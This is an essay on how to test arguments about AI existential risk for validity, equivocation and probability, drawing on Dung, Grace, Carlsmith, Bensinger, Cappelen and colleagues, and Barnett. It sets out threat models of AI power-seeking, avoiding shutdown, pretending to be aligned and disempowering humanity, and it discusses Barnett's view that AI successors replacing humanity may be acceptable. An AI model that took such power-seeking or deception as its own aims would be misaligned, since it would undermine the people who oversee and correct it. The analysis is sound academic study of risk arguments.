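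6. Therefore, AI will have disempowered humanity by 2100. (From 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5)

The argument has the form "A; if A, then B; if B, then C; if C, then D; if D, then E; therefore E". A counterexample would need all five premises to be true and E to be false. If E is false, line 5 can be true only if D is false, line 4 only if C is false, line 3 only if B is false, and line 2 only if A is false. But line 1 is A, so no counterexample is possible and the argument is valid.

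The premise a critic should doubt depends on how Dung defines "capable". He calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. This makes line 5 almost true by definition. It could be false only if the AI existed before 2100 but disempowered humanity after that date. Dung says this openly, and he notes that people also use "capable" in a weaker sense, for having a reasonable chance of success.

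The strong definition makes line 1 harder to defend, because line 1 then means that by 2100 humanity will be able to build AI that would disempower humanity if it tried. Dung argues that such AI would think fast, never tire, copy itself quickly and coordinate almost instantly, that it might speed up AI research, and that people might give it control of vital infrastructure. These are good reasons to think that it would be formidable, but it is harder to show that it would defeat every government, army and rival AI that tried to stop it, as line 1 now requires.

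Someone who supports line 1 in the weaker sense of "capable", having a fair chance of success, cannot treat line 5 as true by definition, because a burglar with a fair chance of opening a safe may still fail. Mixing the two senses would be an equivocation, which Dung's own argument avoids. One way to catch this mistake is to replace a technical word with its definition on every line and reread the argument.

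"Misaligned" needs the same scrutiny. For Dung, an AI is aligned only if it tries to do what its designers want, so even a small deviation makes it misaligned. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. If such systems count as misaligned, line 3 is easy to accept but line 4 becomes harder, because a system with only that flaw would have little reason to overthrow humanity. To support line 4, Dung has to show that some systems will be badly misaligned, for example because they give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment. It helps his case that he expects many companies, states and eventually small groups to build powerful AI, since line 4 requires only some of their systems to be that badly misaligned.

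Dung says that humanity is capable of building something if a large effort to build it would succeed when there is little effort to prevent it. Line 2 therefore also assumes that nobody will prevent it, so an effective worldwide ban would make the line false. People who use the argument to support a ban should treat its conclusion as a forecast of what will happen without one.

### Questions of degree

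The argument "a long ladder will reach the roof, and this ladder is long, so it will reach the roof" looks valid, but words such as "long" have no fixed threshold, and the premises may be true only at different thresholds. For example, a ladder long enough for changing a light bulb may be too short for the roof.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds many gaps of this kind in the usual argument for existential risk. As she reconstructs it, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. Each step is worded as if it were either true or false, but the steps leave open how goal-directed the systems will be, how far their values will differ from human ones, and how much more powerful than people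 they will be.

She describes a range of goal-directedness, with a thermostat near one end and, near the other, a system so determined to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit that it buys research and builds a mining empire. Companies want AI that can pursue goals, but they may not want it to pursue them like that. Many employers would rather hire people who predictably follow rules than people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. A robot that tidies a house by following a huge set of if-then rules would be useful without trying to take control of anything. The argument can fail if its premises use different thresholds for "goal-directed". On an invented scale from 0 to 100, markets and training might produce systems at 40, while only systems above 80 would try to control everything. "Advanced AI will be goal-directed" would then be true if the threshold is 40, and "goal-directed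 AI will try to control everything" would be true if the threshold is 80, but it would not follow that advanced AI will try to control everything.

Values raise a similar problem. People's values differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than a stranger. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that an AI with all human values except one, such as boredom, could lead to a terrible future. Grace replies that leaving out the nose would also ruin a drawing of a face, but AI systems that learn from examples seldom leave out noses. The comparison is less reassuring if an AI might only pretend to have learned the right values, and Grace accepts that such an AI's real values could be almost anything.

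Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an ordinary American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of this difference in power comes from society's accumulated knowledge and cooperation. The phrase "more intelligent than humans" could describe either one AI slightly cleverer than a person or millions of AI systems working together. The single AI should not be able to match the Manhattan Project alone, since building the first atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years. This is weak evidence about what millions of systems could do together, and Grace thinks that enough AI labour probably could take over the world.

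For nearly every gap in the argument, Grace describes a world in which that gap matters. In one, superintelligent systems try to maximise Amazon's market share within more or less legal limits. People buy far too much, but killing everyone is never the best way to increase sales. This is a counterexample to an argument that moves from slightly bad goals to almost certain disaster, but it does not show that disaster is unlikely in the actual world. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no case for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

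She also tests the argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things that no individual can. Yet few people expect corporations to wipe out humanity. A defender can answer that corporations consist of people, who restrain them, or that corporations are not clever or single-minded enough. These answers may well be right, but then the argument for AI risk needs the premises that AI will lack such restraints and will be clever and single-minded enough.

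An author can repair the argument by stating a threshold for goal-directedness and using it in every line. The premise "Markets will produce AI that seeks its goals persistently enough to resist shutdown" can then be combined with a premise about what such AI would do. But it is harder to defend than "AI will be goal-directed", because it requires evidence about how strong the market pressures are and how persistent an AI must be to be dangerous.

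### A checklist of invalid shifts

Four small changes of wording can make a conclusion seem to follow when it doesn't. People on both sides make them.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* notes that the researcher Stuart Armstrong probably meant that very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but that his statement of the thesis reads more naturally as saying that all are almost equally likely. Only the stronger claim would make harmful goals probable, and arguments for the weaker one do not establish it.

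A similar shift turns "most possible agents would" into "AI will". Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that, roughly, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping one's options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and spend its time on one of three activities. If every ranking of these four outcomes counts equally, the agent's favourite is one of the activities in three quarters of the rankings. Thorstad objects that the theorem concerns possible preferences and gives little evidence about which preferences an actual agent will have. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland had thirty states, the agent's favourite would be there in thirty of every thirty-three rankings. The same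 reasoning would then imply that AI will usually confine itself to Dreamland, a prediction few people would want to rely on.

But Thorstad nearly makes the same mistake. He told GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He uses this to illustrate why language models are less likely to exploit badly worded goals. The exchange shows that a model can understand what people mean, but not that a powerful system will act on that understanding.

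*Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, published by AI Impacts, begins with the claim that at least *some* superhuman systems are likely to pursue goals, and adds that such goals will probably be terrible. A later premise is that the future will very likely be bad if *most* superhuman systems have bad goals. All these claims could be true and the future could still be fine if, for example, one system in a hundred pursued terrible goals and the other ninety-nine helped people to contain it. AI Impacts says on the same page that the amount of badly motivated AI matters.

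Sceptics make this shift too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario separates intelligence from values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. But AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, and even if all intelligence came with values, those values might not protect people. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent complained about people who assume that warnings of catastrophe concern only large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The survey also records the reply that the current approach will not lead to general AI at all. Even if that is true, other approaches might still lead to it.

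Dung introduces the worry about superintelligence by writing that if its goals conflicted with humanity's continued existence, humanity "would go extinct". A farmer's goals may conflict with the existence of crows, but crows survive because exterminating them would be difficult and not worth the trouble. Getting from conflict to extinction therefore requires premises that the AI would find extermination worthwhile and would succeed. Lines 4 and 5 of Dung's five-premise argument supply them.

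The reverse mistake is to infer safety from shared values. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who called the destruction of humanity by AI very unlikely and said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Even if it did care about them, that would not be enough to make humanity safe. Many people care about gorillas, yet people have cleared much of the forest where gorillas live. A sceptic also needs the premise that the AI would care enough to put human survival ahead of its other goals.

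*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers whether AI might improve itself at an accelerating rate. It grants that progress might slow down and stop, but says that an intelligence explosion "cannot be prudently ruled out". A reader who took this modest claim as evidence that an explosion is likely would be moving from "not shown safe" to "dangerous". The paper goes further when it says that there is no reason to think intelligence has any limit, but lacking a reason to believe in a limit is different from having a reason to believe there is none. Some tasks do have limits, since no machine can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses.

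Sceptics can just as easily conclude that AI is safe because it has not been shown to be dangerous. Müller and Cannon examine one argument, fail to repair it, and say in the heading of their conclusion that there is "as yet, no sound argument" for existential risk from AI. In that section they admit that they may have overlooked another argument, and they said on the forum that they were not denying the risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) avoids this inference when it discusses Thorstad and other critics. It concludes only that their papers show a lack of support for the claim that AI systems will generally seek power.

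## Working out how likely the conclusion is when the premises are uncertain

A valid argument guarantees its conclusion when all its premises are true, but nobody can be certain of premises about the future of AI. Probability theory offers a weaker guarantee for premises that are likely. To use it, people must give their confidence in each premise as a number between 0 and 1. Few people's confidence is that exact, but Edgington (1995) defends the numbers in *The Logic of Uncertainty* as a useful idealisation, as long as nothing depends on small differences between them.

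### Adams's theorem

In Edgington's example, a student named John reads on a noticeboard that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. On his way there he meets Bright, who mentions an appointment elsewhere, so John infers that Dullard is lecturing. The notice could be wrong and Bright could be lying, so John is not certain of either premise. But if he is 99 per cent sure of each, he should be at least 98 per cent sure that Dullard is lecturing.

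That figure comes from a theorem that the philosopher Ernest Adams made central to probability logic, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing it in 1966. Let the uncertainty of a statement, written u, be one minus its probability. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. For premises A₁ to Aₙ and conclusion C:

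u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

Since the argument is valid, C can be false only if at least one premise is false, so u(C) is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is at most the sum on the right, because the sum counts a situation once for every premise that is false in it.

Edgington illustrates the theorem with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. However the matches lie lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if two premises have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7.

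The guarantee weakens as uncertain premises accumulate. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 will lose" is almost certain, and so is the same statement about every other ticket. Together these premises entail that every ticket will lose, which is false. Each premise has an uncertainty of only one in a million, but their uncertainties add up to 1, so the theorem puts no limit on how uncertain the conclusion can be.

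The theorem gives a lower bound on the conclusion's probability, and the actual probability may be much higher. If premises can be false together, adding their uncertainties overstates the chance that at least one is false. A conclusion can also be true when a premise is false, as in the argument about tigers. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion as uncertain as the theorem allows.

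Small doubts about the premises add up quickly in the columnist's argument for government approval of AI models. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that the models substantially help amateurs to make biological weapons, 0.8 to the claim that the companies cannot prevent this, 0.7 to the claim that the proposed law would greatly reduce the danger at a reasonable cost, and 0.9 to the principle that Congress ought to pass such a law. The uncertainties sum to 0.7, so the theorem guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.3. A reader can therefore consistently find every premise of a valid argument probable and its conclusion improbable. If the four premises are independent, meaning that the truth of some has no bearing on the probability of the others, the probability that all four are true is about 0.45.

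Unnecessary premises lower the bound without making the conclusion any less likely. If the reader also listed the companies' admission that they cannot prevent the misuse, and gave it a probability of 0.8, the bound would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. The reader should therefore remove such premises before doing the sum.

### Plain conditionals and conditional probabilities

People can assign a probability to "if A, then B" in two ways. They can read it as a material conditional, which is true whenever A is false or B is true, and estimate how likely that is. Or they can suppose A is true and estimate how likely B would then be, which is the conditional probability of B given A.

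These two probabilities can be far apart. Suppose someone with a lottery ticket says, "If I win the jackpot, I will give it all to charity." The plain conditional is almost certainly true, because the speaker will almost certainly not win. But the probability that the speaker would give it all away after winning might be one in a hundred.

The difference matters for arguments such as Dung's, in which four conditionals lead step by step from A to E, the disempowerment of humanity. If someone reads the conditionals as plain ones and gives each of the five premises a probability of 0.9, the uncertainties sum to 0.5, so E has a probability of at least 0.5.

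Suppose instead that 0.9 is the probability of each step given that all the earlier steps have happened. The probability that all five happen is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The table shows how this result fits the theorem, assuming that no step can happen without the one before it.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier steps | Uncertainty of the premise, read plainly | Probability that the chain has held so far |
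|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| If A, then B | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| If B, then C | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.729 |
| If C, then D | 0.9 | 0.0729 | 0.6561 |
| If D, then E | 0.9 | 0.0656 | 0.5905 |

Read as a material conditional, "if D, then E" is false only if the first four steps happen and the last does not. The probability of that is 0.6561 × 0.1, or 0.0656. The five premises' uncertainties sum to 0.41, so by the theorem E has a probability of at least 0.59, which is exactly the same as the product. E's probability equals this lower bound because at most one premise can be false, and E cannot happen if any premise is false.

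With 0.7 in place of 0.9, the two readings differ more. Five premises with an uncertainty of 0.3 each have a total uncertainty of 1.5, so on the plain reading the theorem gives no lower bound above zero for the conclusion's probability. On the conditional reading, the product is 0.17. When a speaker puts each step of an argument at 90 per cent, listeners should therefore ask which reading is meant. It will usually be the conditional one, since few people would call an if-then claim likely just because its "if" part is false.

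### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, in each case supposing that the earlier ones were true. Shortened, they are:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power. (65 per cent)
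2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems. (80 per cent)
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. (40 per cent)
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. (65 per cent)
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (40 per cent)
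6. That will be an existential catastrophe. (95 per cent)

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable. When he used low and high figures for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10 per cent. Both estimates predate the release of ChatGPT, so they are more useful as an example of the method than as a current forecast. Someone who now put the first premise at 95 per cent and kept his other figures would get 7.5 per cent.

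Other people who assessed the argument gave very different estimates. Twenty-one superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, gave median estimates of 25, 5 and 40 per cent for the last three premises, and 1 per cent for all six together. The estimates for those three premises multiply to 0.5 per cent, so the product for all six could not reach 1 per cent even if the first three were certain. The median of a group's products can differ from the product of its medians, so this mismatch doesn't imply that any forecaster made a mistake. The product of a group's median answers therefore shouldn't be treated as the group's opinion.

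At the other extreme, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5 per cent was much too low. He preferred an argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, and he put the overall probability above 77 per cent. Much of the disagreement between Soares and the superforecasters is about what people would do after early failures. The superforecasters thought that a trillion dollars of damage would very rarely lead to humanity's disempowerment, whereas Soares expected society to handle the warnings so badly that it could fail even if the technical problem was not especially hard.

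Carlsmith's own career is another example of how a risk claim doesn't settle what to do. Three and a half years after raising his risk estimate above 10 per cent, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining a frontier AI company to help design the character of its Claude models.

### The dispute over long chains

Critics of Carlsmith's method think that splitting a claim into many steps artificially lowers its estimated probability. For example, a commuter might say she is 98 per cent likely to get to work tomorrow. Suppose somebody then divides the same journey into ten steps, from waking up to walking through the office door, and asks how likely each one is. If she is reluctant to go above 95 per cent for any step and gives each one that figure, the product is about 60 per cent. With twenty steps, it is about 36 per cent.

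Carlsmith acknowledged this problem and a similar one, which is that people may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite years of warnings, then the world has proved worse at controlling them than most people now expect. Someone who answers the fifth question without taking that into account will probably give too low a figure.

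As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he already knew his earlier answer, and he said the exercise probably did little to remove the bias. A better test would be to give some people the long version and others the short version.

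Carlsmith's main defence of splitting a claim into premises, given in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is that estimating the claim as a whole can hide how many things it requires. A homeowner who is confident that an extension will be finished by June may have forgotten that the council must approve the plans, the builder must finish another job and the windows must arrive. Each method has a typical error, so it is sensible to estimate the claim both ways and investigate any large difference.

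A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that a 5 per cent risk of disaster means 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen before 2070, which seemed like a lot of confidence. Carlsmith had the opposite worry, because his argument felt to him like one very specific way for the future to go, and such visions are usually wrong. Both are natural reactions to the same number. Rewording the claim can reveal that someone hasn't thought about it carefully, but it is not evidence about AI.

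A further objection is that the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. Carlsmith agreed, and called the product of his probabilities a lower bound. For example, scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a company might release one by accident. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. He left out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as AI giving the wrong people too much power. An argument for regulating AI in general would have to include those.

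Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and Soares object to the direction of the whole calculation. Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong for there to be a catastrophe. Lifland would rather ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If lasting safety requires four achievements, each with a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before, the chance of reaching it is only 41 per cent. A long list of requirements makes an outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is disaster or safety. Which list is correct depends on whether humanity needs all of its safeguards to work or only one of them.

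### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne assume that one is enough. They start from an argument with two premises, which Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, sets out in numbered lines. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. Therefore, AI systems will destroy humanity. (From 1 and 2)

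If humanity survives, at least one premise of this argument must be false. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways this could happen, which they call "survival stories". Line 1 is false if the science proves too hard (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). Line 2 is false if the goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity (alignment) or if people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail.

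To get the probability of destruction, they multiply the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. They work out the result for several imaginary forecasters:

| Chance that the story succeeds if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
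|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| *Humanity is destroyed* | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to the probabilities they give to survival, which are about 34 and 99.99 per cent and differ only by a factor of about three. But it is right that moderate disagreements about each story can produce a huge disagreement about the overall probability of destruction.

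Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent. They point out that someone who thinks there is at most an 80 per cent chance that one of the plateaus will save humanity can keep the total below 5 per cent only by giving alignment and oversight together at least a 75 per cent chance of success in the remaining cases. An optimist may have good reasons for believing this. Svarc defends the alignment story by noting that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries often have conflicting goals but seldom wipe each other out. The reply is that countries deter each other because their power is roughly comparable, which might not be true of people and a superintelligence.

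The calculation also depends on how the safeguards are related. Each probability in the formula already supposes that the earlier safeguards have failed, so the formula does not assume that they are independent. People make a mistake when they choose the numbers as if one failure did not affect the next. Grossi (2025) gives an example in *What are the odds?*. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use aligned AI, which is not available if alignment has failed. Grossi supposes that half of oversight's 50 per cent chance of success depended on this method, which leaves 25 per cent. The probability of destruction then rises from 6.25 to about 9.4 per cent, an increase of a half (Grossi puts it at roughly a third). If a further kind of oversight depends on a successful ban, and all three kinds are equally likely, the probability is 10.4 per cent.

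These figures show the direction of the effect better than its size, because Grossi assumes that every kind of oversight on his list is equally likely, and adding another kind would change the figures. He notes that this way of assigning probabilities is controversial.

Trying one safeguard can also weaken another. In Grossi's example, an accident leads governments to attempt a ban and research loses its funding, but somebody builds a powerful AI anyway, and the methods for overseeing it are out of date. A forecaster can allow for this by estimating how well oversight would work after a failed ban, rather than in general.

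Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, replies that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. Many superhuman AI systems might exist, all with goals that conflict with people's, and none might be able to take over because the others would stop it. Humanity would then survive without a plateau, alignment or anything people would normally call oversight. A forecaster who overlooks such possibilities will overestimate the probability of destruction.

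A forecaster could add a fifth story called "anything else", but nobody knows what probability to give it. Grossi shows that giving it 50 per cent would halve the moderate optimist's risk to about 3.1 per cent. If that category turned out to contain four separate stories with a 50 per cent chance each, the risk would be 0.39 per cent.

Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound. Arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, because they may leave out ways humanity could be destroyed. Together, the two methods give a range, and if the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10 per cent and the moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent conflict in this way, unless the two figures use different definitions of catastrophe. Carlsmith counts the permanent disempowerment of humanity, while Cappelen and colleagues do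 not count a future in which AI rules but leaves people largely free to run their own lives. Even a consistent range protects only against forgotten scenarios, and the true figure may lie outside it if the probabilities within the scenarios are wrong.

In a published response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound, and are happy to add the story about rival AI systems. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. Something else might keep the friend at home, but it probably won't. This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because people know the usual reasons for missing a party from long experience, and nobody has any experience of a species surviving after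 it built something more powerful than itself.

### Cumulative cases

All these calculations treat the case for the risk as a chain or a list of barriers. Some of the people most worried about the risk say they didn't reach their view this way. The philosopher David Chalmers asked whether there was a standard argument, with explicit premises and a conclusion, for "AGI ruin", the view that artificial general intelligence will destroy humanity. Rob Bensinger answered in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) that the actual reason people expect ruin "isn't a crisp deductive argument". He said that they changed their minds gradually in response to many lines of evidence, and that different people give most weight to different ones.

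Combining separate pieces of evidence in this way is legitimate, and detectives do it all the time. Suppose a detective initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the butler is guilty, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then finds a motive, a footprint and a lie, each of which is three times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Each discovery multiplies the odds by three, so they end at 27 to 9, a probability of 75 per cent. If the footprint turns out to be the gardener's, the probability falls to 50 per cent, which is still well above the initial 10 per cent. In a chain of premises, by contrast, refuting one premise removes all the support that the chain gave to its conclusion.

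This calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, whether the butler is guilty or innocent. If three witnesses say he had a knife, but all heard it from the same neighbour, they count as one witness, and the probability is only 25 per cent. Similarly, if three arguments for AGI ruin all assume that advanced AI will pursue its goals single-mindedly, counting them as three separate reasons makes the cumulative case look stronger than it is.

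A cumulative case is also harder to criticise if nobody writes it down. Bensinger is surely right that people find it hard to say exactly what persuaded them, but someone who wants to persuade a government can still list the main pieces of evidence, estimate how much more likely each would be if the danger were real than if it were not, and say which pieces overlap. The result can serve as the risk claim in a deductive argument for a policy.

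Bensinger did supply an argument with numbered premises, to help organise the discussion. It concerns AI that can reason about the hard sciences at least as well as people. In brief:

1. By default, such systems will want to kill everyone if they can, provided they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
2. By default, they won't value human survival for its own sake.
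3. By default, developers will make early systems capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If it is very likely that no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination will come first, then, given 1, 2 and 3, it is very likely that early systems will kill everyone.
5. It is very likely that no such breakthrough will come first.
6. Therefore, it is very likely that early systems will kill everyone. (From 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5)

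The argument is valid, but line 4 involves an unstated multiplication of probabilities. Suppose that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent, and that each "by default" claim has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given no breakthrough and the claims before it. The chance that there is no breakthrough and all three claims hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. That is alarming, but it is not "very likely" in the sense of line 5. For this route alone to make human extinction 90 per cent likely, the four probabilities would have to average about 97 per cent.

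## Stating what would be lost, and for whom

People often leave out the value claim, the second of the four steps, because nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible. But they disagree about why, and their reasons affect how long a delay they should accept to make extinction less likely.

### Evaluations inside factual premises

Some words both describe a thing and judge it. A gardener who complains that the lawn is full of weeds is saying that certain plants grow there and that they shouldn't. A neighbour who likes dandelions can agree that the plants are there but disagree that they shouldn't be.

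"There is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe" also combines a report with a judgement. To separate them, the speaker can describe the event in terms that an opponent could accept, and put the evaluation on its own line:

1. There is a 10 per cent chance that AI systems will permanently take control of the world's governments, armies and economies.
2. This would be far worse for people than keeping control themselves.

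Someone who thinks machines would govern better than politicians could accept line 1 and reject line 2. Carlsmith's six premises already separate the two, with one premise stating that humanity's disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gave that premise 95 per cent, which leaves a small chance that people lose power and things go well.

In Dung's sense, any AI that doesn't try to do what its designers want is "misaligned", although the word suggests a defect. If the designers work for a dictator who wants a new nerve gas, a system that refuses to help them is misaligned, and most people would be glad that it refused. An argument from "this AI is misaligned" to "this AI is bad" therefore needs a premise about whose wishes the AI disregards and whether those wishes are good.

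Opponents of regulation do the same with "stifle", which implies that the thing held back ought to flourish. The factual claim in "this rule would stifle AI" might be that companies would release 20% fewer models next year. A supporter of the rule could agree with that claim and consider it an advantage.

"Existential" causes the most confusion, because writers disagree about who has to survive. Many mean humanity, but Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, wrote of outcomes that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically curtail its potential. If an AI killed everyone and then founded a thriving civilisation across the galaxy, humanity would be extinct, but intelligent life from Earth arguably would not be. An argument equivocates if it uses Bostrom's sense to show that existential risk matters more than almost anything else, and the sense that refers only to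 humanity to show that AI poses such a risk.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, one of the three critics who wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued in 2025 that effective altruists' usual case for delaying AI has a gap of this kind. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them reason that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth far more than reaching a prosperous future slightly sooner, and that delaying AI would reduce the risk.

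The reasoning works for an asteroid that would wipe out all complex life. But AI systems that replaced humanity might build a flourishing civilisation of their own. An impartial utilitarian, who wants the world to contain as much well-being as possible and doesn't mind whose it is, might then have lost much less. Barnett compares the change to the succession of generations, in which everyone alive also dies and others take over. In standard form, his argument is roughly this:

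1. The usual case for delaying AI treats the replacement of humanity by AI as the loss of nearly all future value.
2. Impartial utilitarianism supports this only if there is good reason to think that an AI civilisation would contain far less well-being than a human one.
3. People who make the usual case seldom give such a reason.
4. *(Added)* If 1, 2 and 3 are true, the usual case probably rests on an unstated preference for the human species.
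5. Therefore, the usual case probably rests on an unstated preference for the human species. (From 1, 2, 3 and 4)

The argument is valid, but its weakest line is line 4, a linking conditional. Someone who is horrified when a museum burns down may give no evidence that the paintings were originals because they take it for granted, not because they are especially fond of museums. Similarly, supporters of delay may take it for granted that an AI civilisation would contain little well-being. Their unstated premise would then be a forecast rather than a preference for their own species.

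Barnett replies that many effective altruists think consciousness depends on how a system processes information rather than on what it is made of, so they should expect AI systems to be conscious. This makes it less likely that they are relying on an unstated forecast that AI systems won't be conscious, but they could still be assuming that AI systems would fill the galaxy with paperclips.

The conclusion is also narrow. Barnett accepts that someone could construct a utilitarian case for delay, and he doesn't claim to have shown that a future run by AI would be as good as one run by people. Line 5 doesn't imply that anyone should speed AI up, and his case for doing so rests on the interests of people alive today.

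### Three replies to Barnett

Critics can answer that AI successors might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation could be productive without anyone there to experience it. Barnett thinks that economic pressure will produce AI systems with complex preferences, and that many arguments for AI risk also assume this, so denying it weakens the case for AI risk too. But "preferences" may have two meanings here. A chess program prefers winning in the sense that it reliably chooses winning moves, and a similar tendency on a larger scale could make an AI dangerous. It doesn't follow that anything matters to the program. A critic can therefore consistently hold that AI systems will have preferences that threaten people without having the kind that give a life value.

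Other critics accept line 5 and see nothing wrong with it. They say that people can judge the future only by values they hold, and that most people value the continuation of humanity. The next generation will share much of the present one's culture and biology, and an AI might share far less. Barnett suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the preference is. He also expects that AI systems trained on human data will inherit a good deal from people. How much is a factual question that nobody can answer yet.

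Barnett describes two futures to show that the human species matters less to people than they think. In one, everyone alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia and dies painlessly, and conscious aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and dies in pain, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first, and they probably would, but that choice mainly shows that people prefer a hundred good years to two terrible ones. A fairer test would give everyone the same hundred years in both cases and vary only who comes afterwards. Anyone who then preferred humans would place some value on the species, and could state that as a premise and say how much it weighs against other things.

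Critics also reply that the burden of proof is on Barnett. They say that he makes a strong claim in holding that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one, and that he cannot establish it by accusing doubters of prejudice. He answers that an AI civilisation might be much better or much worse, so people should suspend judgement. But suspending judgement is different from treating the two civilisations as equally valuable. Someone who gives AI successors a 50 per cent chance of having no value and a 50 per cent chance of being as valuable as humanity should value them, on average, half as much as humanity. To value them equally, that person would have to think that the successors, if they had any value, would be twice as valuable as humanity.

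Barnett's argument requires only that his opponents have given little evidence of a great loss, so he doesn't need to assume that AI successors would be just as good. Someone who rejects a delay because they would be just as good has to defend that claim.

### The long future

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers how much is at stake if every future life counts. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it would then mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

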